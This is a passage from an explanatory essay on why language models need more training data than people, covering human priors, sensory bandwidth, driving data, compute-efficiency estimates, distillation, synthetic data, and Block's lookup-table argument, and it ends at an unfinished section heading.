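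In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much background knowledge helps people play a video game. They built a simple game with platforms, ladders, spikes and a key, then made versions that hid its familiar features. Some versions replaced the objects with plain blocks or used background textures to hide which surfaces would support the player. Another rotated the game by 90 degrees so that gravity pulled sideways. When they hid all the main visual clues about objects at once, people took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under 2. Players explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorizing sequences of moves.

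They also tested a learning program on a smaller, related game. Hiding what the objects were made little difference to the program because it had no prior knowledge that ladders are for climbing. But it learned more slowly when objects with the same function no longer looked alike.

Background knowledge made people at least ten times faster at this game. The true effect is probably larger, because even in the hardest version players understood that objects persist and that pressing a key moves something on the screen. But the experiment doesn't separate what people inherit from what they learn in childhood, and a factor of ten is much smaller than 50,000.

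Tsividis and colleagues (2021) gave a program built-in concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals, and it learned Atari-style games almost as quickly as people do. Critics object that the result shows little about deep learning, because the program wasn't a neural network. It does suggest that a learner with the right concepts doesn't need an exotic method of learning, but the researchers had to supply the concepts by hand.

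### Sight and the other senses

Children also see, hear and touch the things that words refer to. The opposing essay estimates how much information this adds. Each eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. From recordings of guinea-pig retinas, Koch and colleagues (2006) estimated that each fibre carries about 10 bits a second, so one human eye sends about 10 million bits a second. The second eye sees nearly the same scene and might add 20%. A child is awake for about 200 million seconds in the first 12 years, so the total is

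$$1.2\times 10^{7}\ \text{bits/s}\times 2\times 10^{8}\ \text{s}=2.4\times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

or about 300 terabytes. The largest training corpora with published sizes have about 40 trillion tokens. At roughly 4 bits per token after compression, they contain $1.6\times10^{14}$ bits, which is 15 times less than the child has seen. The AI researcher Yann LeCun had arrived at an even bigger advantage for children by assuming that each fibre carries 80 bits a second.

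Dwarkesh reaches the opposite result, estimating that a person takes in a total of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens across all the senses. The two estimates differ mainly in their units. If a model turned one picture per second into 250 tokens, the same 200 million seconds would produce 50 billion tokens, far fewer than a leading model is trained on. But each token would represent about 48,000 bits from the eyes. Neither count is much help, because most of what we see is predictable from what we saw a moment before.

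People who are blind or deaf provide better evidence. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who thinks the brain learns fundamentally better than current networks do, estimates that vision makes up more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain. Yet people who are blind from birth, and people who are both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent and competent as anyone else, except at tasks that depend on a sense they lack. Dwarkesh adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language.

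This makes it very unlikely that human intelligence depends on the quantity of sensory data, though the senses could still play a smaller role. A deafblind child can still pick up a cup, feel its weight and spell the word for it into someone's hand. Frank lists this kind of grounding as one possible reason children learn efficiently, along with the fact that adults simplify what they say and respond to what the child does. Pretraining doesn't include this kind of exchange, so a model has no way to get a word explained on request.

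### The size of the brain

The brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, and Dwarkesh puts leading models at around five trillion parameters. The brain's larger size might therefore explain part of why people need less data, but he points out that under the Chinchilla law, extra parameters can reduce the data a model needs by at most about a factor of ten.

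That limit applies to one way of training one type of network, so we can't use it to infer how much the brain's learning method gains from size. A synapse may also do more or less than a parameter. Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) needed a network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single nerve cell, though much of what they imitated may be useless to the brain.

Byrnes accepts that the brain could be a huge network like a language model, made data-efficient by its size. He thinks it isn't, partly because people keep learning throughout their lives and partly because the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer. If he is right, a better algorithm could reduce both the data and the compute that models need, but if size and priors explain the gap in data efficiency, closing it will probably take more compute.

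### Twenty hours of driving practice

Dwarkesh says that even if all 16 years before a teenager learns to drive count as practice, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. We can check this roughly using miles driven. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its system engaged. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 7 million hours for Waymo and 330 million for Tesla. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours, so the ratios are about 70 for Waymo and 3,600 for Tesla. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, which would bring its ratio closer to Dwarkesh's range.

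Neither total is the minimum a machine needs. The cars keep collecting miles after they have learned to drive, and the companies want a driver much safer than a teenager who has just passed a test. A system needs many millions of miles or a very good simulator to learn to handle something that happens once in a million miles.

The opposing essay adds that the driving program has to fit on the car's computer. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has several thousand times as many synapses. A small network has to make up for its size with more data.

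Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 20 or 30 hours of driving lessons with a company's whole dataset, because the teenager also learned during childhood. In his fairer comparison, any existing general learning algorithm would get the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, then 30 hours of driving. He argues that if this produced a competent driver, somebody would have done it, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

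The reply to Byrnes is that such a network might be too large for a car, and that a scaled-up version of a known method has perhaps a 60% chance of learning to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. But two years of continuous driving is 17,500 hours, nearly 600 times as much as the teenager gets. Even according to the same reply, some algorithmic ideas are still missing. Byrnes has the stronger argument, although the lack of such a system so far is only modest evidence that nobody could build one.

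### Practice in imagination

Some programs learn from little real experience by practising in simulation. EfficientZero V2 (Wang et al., 2024) learns a model of how a game responds to its actions and uses it to try out moves before making them. As the model improves, the program also uses it to reanalyse old play and learn from that play again. The researchers tested the program on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play on each.

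To combine the results, they put the scores on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player's score. EfficientZero V2 averaged 2.43, with a median of 1.29. The average hides enormous differences between games:

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human player |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
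| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

The program beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games. Most of its big wins came in games that depend on quick reactions and give points often. It did worst in games where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring. In *Private Eye*, the program has to find a reward by chance before it can learn what the game is about, whereas a person already knows that a detective looks for clues.

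Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) applied the idea to a much richer world with Dreamer 4, which learned to simulate the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It then practised entirely inside its own simulation and became the first program to obtain diamonds without touching the real game during training. Obtaining diamonds takes thousands of steps. Earlier systems that learned from recordings had used 100 times more data and did worse. The simulation could learn most of how actions affect the world even when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included a record of which keys the players had pressed. Even so, 2,500 hours is more than a year of full-time play.

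Whether imagined practice should count as data is debatable. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess and similar games, learned from about 40 million games against itself. Later programs in the same family showed that a learner can work out a game's rules from some real play and do the rest of its practice in its own model of the game. One could therefore say that AlphaZero needed only about 100 games of data. Byrnes replies that he would still care about the 40 million, because that number is central to how such systems learn. A person replaying a conversation in their head also notices little else, so in people replay mostly replaces new experience.

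Whether to count self-play games as data depends on what we want to know. The rules of chess determine which moves are good, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power would need no games. AlphaZero's games are therefore a form of computation, and someone deciding whether a scarce supply of data is enough can leave them out. But a comparison of learning algorithms should count them. No grandmaster has played or imagined anything close to AlphaZero's 40 million games, so AlphaZero learns much less from each one. The same is true in StarCraft II. DeepMind's AlphaStar trained on the equivalent of about 18 years of human games and about 13,300 years of self-play, while a person can become competitive in under a year.

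### Adding one skill to an educated mind

Dwarkesh points out that even pretrained models need many expert examples to learn a single skill, such as turning old documents into polished Word files. This is still his strongest point against the argument that evolution and childhood explain why people need fewer examples.

One reason is that reinforcement learning gets so little information from each attempt. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, a pass-or-fail verdict carries on average

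$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is one bit when $p$ is one half, but only 0.011 bits when $p$ is one in a thousand. A thousand attempts at such a difficult task would yield about 11 bits, even if each attempt ran to thousands of words. A teacher who points to the line where a student went wrong provides more information than that in one sentence. Expert examples help by raising $p$, which makes every later attempt more informative.

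Another reason is that developers have little incentive to be economical. Dwarkesh points out that a company can spread the cost of teaching a skill over billions of conversations, so even very wasteful training pays for itself. We therefore can't infer from the amount of data companies buy how few examples would have been enough. Companies also want the skill to work reliably for millions of customers with different documents, which is more than we would expect of someone who has just learned it.

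In-context learning looks much more like human learning. A leading model can often use an unfamiliar notation after one example, and it can work with a new software tool after going through the documentation once. The best models now need fewer actions than a typical person on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Frank wrote in 2023 that people learn in context from far less data than even the smallest language models, but he counted all of the models' pretraining data. A comparison that leaves out an adult's schooling should also leave out pretraining.

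For a task that fits into a prompt, this is the fairest comparison available, and the million-fold gap largely disappears. It is hard to be sure the task is new to the model, since the training text may contain something like it. The bigger limitation is that the learning ends with the conversation, whereas someone who spends a month on a new programming language will remember much of it a year later and will find the next language easier. To make the skill last, the developer has to change the model's parameters, and the usual ways of doing that again require large numbers of examples.

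A direct test would be to invent a programming language, give an experienced programmer and a model the same manual and exercises, and test both a month later without the manual. Researchers could then count how many more exercises the model needed to train on to match what the programmer remembered.

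## Whether data, computation or better methods drove recent progress

Language models still need far more examples than people do to learn a lasting skill, but they have improved greatly since 2012. Since then, developers have used more compute, trained on more and better text, and improved the networks and training procedures. To compare how much each change contributed, researchers convert them all into equivalent amounts of compute.

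### Compute efficiency gain

A compute efficiency gain is the factor by which a better method or dataset cuts the compute needed for the same capability. If an old method takes $10^{20}$ operations to reach some score and a new one takes $2\times10^{19}$, the gain is 5.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the gain from the biggest change of the period, the switch from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM, an older type of network, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. They trained small networks of both types, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and recorded the lowest loss each type reached for each amount of compute. They then subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss a perfect predictor would have, and fitted a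 curve to the best results. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to bring the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5.

The gain grows because the two curves have different slopes. If the LSTM's remaining loss falls as $aC^{-p}$ and the transformer's as $bC^{-q}$, where $C$ is compute, then the gain at a remaining loss of $L$ is

$$G(L)=\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C_{\text{transformer}}}=\frac{a^{1/p}}{b^{1/q}}\,L^{-(1/p-1/q)}$$

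The transformer's curve is steeper, so $q$ is larger than $p$, and the gain $G$ rises as the remaining loss $L$ falls. From the two measurements, $1/p-1/q$ is about 4.2, so each further 10% cut in $L$ makes $G$ about 56% larger. A method's compute efficiency gain is the same at every loss only if its curve runs parallel to the old method's curve.

### Estimates from published models

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the overall rate of progress from published results, rather than by training pairs of models for comparison. The results covered about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on a few standard texts. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla law in which model size and the amount of text are each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with publication date. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved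 about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, that is a 22,000-fold gain in compute efficiency, while actual training compute grew about a million-fold.

They also estimated that scaling accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement between particular models. This figure doesn't separate compute from data, because training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so scaling includes the amount of text. Between a simple recurrent network from 2012 and GPT-3, for example, they attribute 48.6% of the improvement to larger models and 32.4% to larger datasets. They attribute another 16.8% to "data efficiency", but acknowledge that their method can't distinguish better text from better use of the same text. Data's share of this improvement could therefore be between a third and a half.

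The 22,000-fold figure is also an extrapolation, and no comparison in their dataset shows even a 10,000-fold gain. In a 2026 review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho concedes that the 2024 method wrongly treated all labs as equally good at any given time. The critic Parker Whitfill argued that progress might actually be up to nine times slower.

### Two methods whose benefit grows with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern transformer and undid its improvements one at a time, including its encoding of word order and the procedure that updates its parameters. Most of these improvements had raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplied together, the separate gains implied that the modern transformer would be 21.7 times more efficient than an LSTM, but the measured gain was only 7.9-fold. Even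 with published estimates for inventions they hadn't tested, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

Comparing curves at several scales closed most of the gap. A transformer without the improvements made after 2017 had almost the same slope as a modern one, so those improvements are worth about the same at any scale. The switch from LSTMs to transformers is worth more the more compute a developer uses. So is the switch from Kaplan's advice on dividing compute between model size and text to Hoffmann's. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to $1.3\times10^{22}$ operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

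| Change | Compute efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 |
| From Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

Because these gains multiply, their shares are calculated using logarithms. The top two rows account for 88% of the total. Much of what looked like a steady stream of inventions therefore came from two changes whose benefits grew as training used more computation. With only $10^{16}$ operations, the total gain might be as low as a factor of 20.

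The estimated rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. The series becomes about 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but stays twice as efficient as ordinary transformers throughout.

One of the two big "algorithmic" changes was a change in data. Hoffmann advised using more text for the same compute, which doesn't make the network learn more from each word.

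The total depends on a very long extrapolation, since the LSTM experiments used less than $10^{17}$ operations. Epoch AI's review, which came out before the current version of the paper, gives a gain of over 20,000 at $10^{23}$ operations. Developers have worked harder on tuning transformers than large LSTMs, so tuning might explain part of the difference in slope. The experiments also didn't compare datasets. Losses measured on different kinds of text aren't comparable, so loss is a poor way to judge whether a new dataset is better.

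### Better data for the same compute

The best argument for data that Ho found is by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who wrote in August 2025 that forecasters use "algorithmic progress" to mean all progress that compute can't explain, although a large part of it comes from better data. The architecture of Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, is almost identical to that of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, but Qwen3 is much more capable. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions, aimed at the abilities that developers test. Millidge compares the two models to equally talented children taking an exam, one of whom has been drilled for it since birth.

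Millidge offered this as an impression from working in the field and gave no measurements. Qwen3's dataset was also bigger, so some of its advantage comes from more compute. Critics replied that models were also improving at tasks nobody had trained them on, such as playing Pokémon, which training for specific tests wouldn't explain. Some people cited Gundlach's results as support for Millidge, but one of Gundlach's co-authors rejected that reading because the paper measures loss and contains no claim about what improved the models' abilities.

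Millidge also suggested a way to settle the question, which was to train old and new model recipes on old and new data. A group did this in 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, it chose one published recipe and one public dataset, then trained models on every combination. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The datasets ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection filtered by a program trained to predict which pages improve a model. The researchers compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At $10^{19}$ operations they found these gains:

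| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| The model recipe | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| The dataset | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Both | 1.57 | about 15 |

Data produced a much larger gain in this experiment (12.0 versus 3.7), but the two gains don't multiply, so they aren't shares of a known total. If they did multiply, changing both would give a gain of about 44. The researchers call the gains mostly independent because adding the two effects explained 88% of the variation in test scores. Effects can add in scores without multiplying in compute, because a fixed increase in score doesn't always correspond to the same factor of compute.

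The researchers warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. Much of that work made larger training runs possible, by keeping the parameters from growing out of control or fitting the calculation into memory, and this benefit doesn't show up in a small experiment. Small models also gain more from careful filtering because they have less room for useless material. DeepSeek-R1 took about $4\times10^{24}$ operations to train, 400,000 times as many as the largest models in the experiment. The researchers tuned little besides the learning rate, and they didn't test synthetic data or examples written by experts.

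"Better data" can also just mean data closer to the test. One of the later datasets, the Pile, includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, and models trained on it did worse than models trained on OpenWebText. The researchers suggest that such text helps little with everyday multiple-choice questions. A test of programming or legal research might have ranked the datasets differently.

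This experiment contradicts Gundlach's less than it seems to, because both the oldest and the newest recipe were transformers and the switch from LSTMs was already complete. The 3.7-fold gain from six years of later improvements fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that those improvements add up to less than a factor of ten. They also cite a comparison of datasets at $10^{20}$ to $10^{22}$ operations, much closer to the scale of real models. The creators of one carefully filtered dataset reported a tenfold gain, but most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other.

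Epoch AI's review concludes that data and scale both matter. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the fall is between twofold and fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which is hard to believe because both are transformers with fairly similar designs. Ho thinks better data explains part of the difference, and notes that models improved in the previous year though training compute grew little.

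Some of this progress depends on which compute researchers count. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities and took only 3% as much compute to train. But the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT's training required. Training both models took slightly more compute than training BERT alone.

### The catching-up argument

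Dwarkesh infers that data matters from how quickly rivals catch up. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, are only about four months behind the best closed ones. A rival can send a leading model questions through its public interface and train on the answers, a practice called distillation. Distillation doesn't reveal the leading lab's training tricks or small architectural refinements. If those were driving most progress, Dwarkesh argues, catching up would be harder than it is. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* similarly argues that no lab can stay ahead for long while it sells access to its model.

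Rivals catch up quickly by most measures. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the leading models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how much earlier a public closed model had matched each open release's score: 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon Ergo. The gap is wider for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven months for working out furniture assembly from photographs. The true gap may be wider still, because leading labs can have better unreleased models and rivals may train specifically for the benchmarks.

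Distillation is also effective. DeepSeek used its R1 model to train several smaller ones, which Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares on tests of mathematics and graduate-level science:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled model | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled model | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
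| Distilled model | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough to do this, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold. But distillation alone isn't enough to produce a leading reasoning model, which usually also takes a large amount of reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts.

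Dwarkesh's argument is weakest in assuming that training tricks stay secret. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs built their own within months. DeepSeek-R1 may have taken a tenth of o1's compute, although the figure for o1 is a guess. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months with little public information. Researchers also change jobs and talk to each other. According to SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, each era begins with one lab's breakthrough, which the others reverse-engineer. It finds that open developers have taken half as long to catch up with each generation as with the one before.

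Even if the tricks stayed secret, distillation wouldn't show that data had put the leader ahead. Suppose a lab trained on the same text as everyone else and built a better model only by inventing a better training procedure. Its rivals could close the gap just as quickly by training on the model's answers, because those answers reflect everything that made the model good, including the compute and the methods.

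Rivals have other ways to catch up. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers, purchased training environments, and Chinese companies' own compute, talent and data.

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. By a rough calculation, a tenfold disadvantage in compute should put a lab 7 to 11 months behind if training compute grows fourfold a year and better methods and data contribute another factor of 3 to 10 annually. If the lag is only four months, the rivals are making up a factor of about three or four through greater efficiency, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for distillation. They are making up less if the gap in training compute is smaller than the gap in total spending, as it may be. Epoch AI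 concludes that compute is still the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier.

The speed of catching up is good evidence that a model's abilities are easy to copy from its output, but weak evidence about where those abilities came from.

### Data that a model makes for itself

The lab with the best model has no better model to copy, so it has to get new training data elsewhere. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses compute to produce some of that data. Epoch AI's review cites a rough estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some mathematics and science benchmarks as they would have from about ten times more pretraining compute.

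When developers train a model on its own successful attempts at a problem, it isn't obvious whether to attribute the improvement to data or to computation. A token count treats the attempts as data, whereas Chollet's definition of experience includes only information that the learner lacks, and his measure ignores how long a calculation takes. Suppose that a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, and the developer trains it on that one successful attempt, which is several thousand words long. If the software numbers the attempts and fixes the random choices in each, anyone who has the model can regenerate the successful attempt from its number alone, which is about 10 bits long. By Chollet's definition, the thousands of words therefore add about 10 bits of experience, on top of whatever the problem and the checker contain. The rest is computation, as with AlphaZero's games against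 itself.

Human data still matters because people supply most of the problems and checkers. Surge AI had over $1 billion in revenue in a year, mostly from selling human-made training data, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Part of that spending goes to training environments, which often imitate a website or an office program. People also provided the text and worked examples that gave the model its chance of one success in a thousand. Once those are in place, more compute can produce more training data without more human writing.

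Whether this counts as intelligence depends on the definition. We give students credit for learning from practice problems when their only outside help is an answer key, and a model that improves by checking its own work is doing something similar. But a student might do a textbook problem only once or twice, as Dwarkesh notes, while a model needs far more attempts. By Chollet's definition, a learner would be more intelligent if it got more from each attempt, but not if it were just allowed more attempts.

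When a small model trains on the answers of a larger, stronger model, by contrast, it gets information it couldn't have produced itself in any reasonable number of attempts. For the small model, those answers are ordinary data, even though no person wrote them.

### Sutton's objection to synthetic data

Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", thinks the industry is getting its data from the wrong place. In a 2026 podcast, he called its turn to synthetic data "just a big mistake", according to the technology news site The Next Web.

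Sutton argues that nobody can generate synthetic data for other people's minds, and that any simulation of the physical world is tiny compared with the world itself. More generally, his "big world hypothesis" is that the world is always more complex than an agent or its simulator, so the agent's picture of it is only approximate and needs constant updating. He adds that someone has to decide which synthetic data to generate, which brings back the human judgement that "The Bitter Lesson" warned against.

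Sutton wants agents to learn from what happens when they act, and to keep learning for as long as they run. "All learning is continual," he says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. *The OaK Architecture* (2025), from the Canadian AI institute Amii, describes his proposed design. Every part of the agent keeps learning, each parameter has its own learning rate that the system adjusts, and the agent keeps forming new concepts. Networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, an obstacle Sutton considers "totally curable". He and Javed, a former student, have founded a company called Oak Lab. They hope to build, within five to ten years, a trillion-parameter mind that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses.

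Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models get worse when each generation trains on synthetic text from the one before, an effect called model collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues then found that this happens when synthetic text replaces human text, but not when developers add it to the human text they already have. In practice, developers add a lot of synthetic text. Microsoft trained Phi-4 on about 400 billion synthetic tokens, and Nvidia has released a synthetic dataset of about 10 trillion.

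Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards already meets some of Sutton's demands, because the model learns from the results of its own attempts. Sutton's objection to simulations doesn't apply in mathematics, because a program that checks a proof isn't approximating anything. It is more serious in subjects such as nursing or diplomacy, where a checker would have to simulate how people react. The learning also usually stops when the developer releases the model, which is what Sutton most wants to change about current practice.

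His alternative would make sample efficiency more important. A model can attempt a mathematics problem a thousand times in parallel, and 999 failures waste only some electricity, but a robot learning to carry a patient or an agent learning to run a business can't fail that often.

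## What a lookup table is and when a model counts as one

A model trained on millions of its own attempts could still be only a lookup table. To decide whether it is, we need a stricter definition than "a list of inputs with their outputs", because such a list can describe any system's behaviour.

### A stricter definition

A lookup table for a function $f$ is a stored set of pairs $(x, f(x))$, together with a procedure that does nothing but find the pair whose first element is exactly $x$ and return the second. It therefore needs a separate entry for every input it covers, and no entry affects the output for any other input. If someone changes the entry for 7 × 8 in a multiplication table to 54, only that product changes.

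Whether a system is a lookup table depends on how it works, which its answers may not reveal. In *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, the blogger julianrdcosta compares two chips that multiply single digits. One is a memory with 100 cells, each holding a product. The other is a small circuit that calculates the product by shifting and adding. Both give the same answers to all 100 problems, so telling them apart requires opening them up or trying to extend them to larger numbers. To multiply ten-digit numbers, the memory would need $10^{20}$ cells, while the circuit would only need to be somewhat bigger.

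Some tasks can only be done with a lookup table. No rule derives a country's capital from its name, so people and models both have to store capitals. The same model could look up capitals and calculate sums, so we have to ask whether it acts as a lookup table on each task separately.

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined what became the best-known lookup table in philosophy. He wanted to refute the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. The Turing test checks for that capacity by having a judge exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which.

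A person can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Block imagined a huge team of programmers listing every such conversation in which the second speaker's replies make sense, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a remark, a machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. After the judge's next remark, the machine keeps only the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.

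This machine would pass any Turing test of up to an hour, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun for exactly that conversation. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. But he thought a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, even though people had built it. So the thought experiment counts against language models being intelligent only if they work like his machine.

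### Replies about size

Block expected critics to object that his machine would be impossibly large. If there are $10^{15}$ meaningful 20-word sentences, a figure he chose arbitrarily, there are $10^{1500}$ possible conversations of 100 sentences. He mainly answered that a claim about what intelligence is must hold in every conceivable case, and his machine is conceivable. He added that it might be physically possible if matter in some part of the universe can be divided without limit.

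*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) accepts that the machine is conceivable, but argues that physics limits how much information a region of space can hold, however finely its matter divides. English carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of plausible conversations. Shieber generously allows the universe a capacity of $10^{200}$ bits, or roughly $2^{670}$. A table filling the universe would run out of entries after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. With a capacity of $10^{1200}$ bits, it would still run out after about 800 words. The calculations for *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) reduce the limit to about 27 seconds, because signals from the far side of such a large table would take too long to arrive.

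In *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque (2009) replaces conversation with addition, a task for which we know a better method than a table. A person who can't add sits in a room, receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and looks up each total in Book A. The book has a chapter for each possible first number, a section for each possible second number, and so on, with the correct total at the end. It would need $10^{200}$ entries. An abridged edition with $10^{20}$ entries would be useless, because it would have a one in $10^{180}$ chance of covering a random list.

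Book B is a pamphlet containing a 10 × 10 table of single-digit sums and instructions for working through the numbers one column at a time, carrying digits to the left. Levesque argues that someone who memorized Book B would really be adding, even if they had never heard of addition.

Book B also contains a small lookup table, but changing one of its entries spoils a huge number of answers, rather than just one as in Book A. Levesque shows that Book B's table could be enormous and the person using it would still be adding. Suppose the person had a device that stored the sums of all $10^{20}$ pairs of ten-digit numbers, and used it repeatedly to add up a list of twenty. This would be ordinary addition with ten-digit blocks in place of digits. It counts as addition because the procedure breaks a problem into parts, combines the results, and extends easily to longer lists. So finding a table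 inside a language model would not show that the whole model is one.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes that a lookup table for conversations of limited length would be finite, so no theorem about what computers can calculate in principle rules out a machine that passes the Turing test. Anyone who thinks such a machine is impossible has to argue that it would need too much time or memory. Aaronson also describes a popular reply to thought experiments like Block's. According to this reply, a program small enough to exist could pass the test only if it contained concepts and some ability to reason, because nothing else would explain how so little storage produced so many good answers. He finds this argument extremely interesting but is reluctant to endorse it as an account of what makes something a mind.

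A system's small size alone is little evidence that it isn't a lookup table. One of Levesque's examples is a speaker who answers everything with "I love the Yankees!", which takes only one stored sentence. The argument from size works only for a system that replies well to an enormous range of inputs.

### Counting the entries for a language model

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The number of different prompts that are 20 tokens long is

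$$50{,}000^{20}\approx 9.5\times10^{93}$$

or about $10^{94}$, which is a hundred trillion times the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but leaving those out doesn't help for long. At four characters per token and one bit per character, there are still about $2^{80}$, or $10^{24}$, plausible prompts of 20 tokens, and $10^{120}$ of 100 tokens. julianrdcosta did the full calculation for Pythia-12b, a fairly small open model that accepts up to 2,048 tokens. The table would take up about $10^{9641}$ bytes, while the model takes up 40 gigabytes.

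No language model is therefore a literal table with an entry for every prompt. A model could store entries only for the prompts in its training text, but then it would have nothing to return for a new prompt. Millière and Buckner also deny that language models are literally Block's machine, partly because they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

The count shows that different prompts must share whatever the model has stored, but not how they share it. The sharing could still be crude.

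### Where the table came from

In *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), Yudkowsky asks how a giant lookup table (the "GLUT" of the title) could come to contain sensible answers. A table filled in at random would almost certainly produce gibberish. If a table produces good conversation, some process must have selected its entries, as the programmers did for Block's machine, and that process is the place to look for intelligence.

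McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, suggests a different origin for the table. He imagines a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind. Software that optimizes programs sometimes "unrolls" a loop by writing out a repeated instruction several times. Unrolling the Aunt Bertha program completely, for every conversation that fits into an hour, would produce a tree of instructions of the form "if the judge types this, reply with that". (McDermott puts the tree at $10^{17,500}$ branching points, although his own figures, $10^{367}$ possible remarks and 50 exchanges, give $10^{18,350}$.) The replies stay the same throughout the unrolling, and he sees no step at which an intelligent program would stop being intelligent. He concludes that we can't dismiss the table as unintelligent.

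This doesn't follow, because the two ends can differ even without a sharp boundary between them. A man who loses his hair one strand at a time still ends up bald. By the time the tree is finished, the optimizing software has worked out Aunt Bertha's side of every possible conversation, so all the thinking happened before the judge typed anything.

When a language model repeats a passage from its training text, whoever wrote the passage did the thinking. Repetition can't fully explain a proof that nobody had written, such as the one GPT-5.6 Sol found for the cycle double cover conjecture. The model's own computation must have contributed something to that proof, even if it only combined pieces that people had supplied.

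### Two lookup tables that exist

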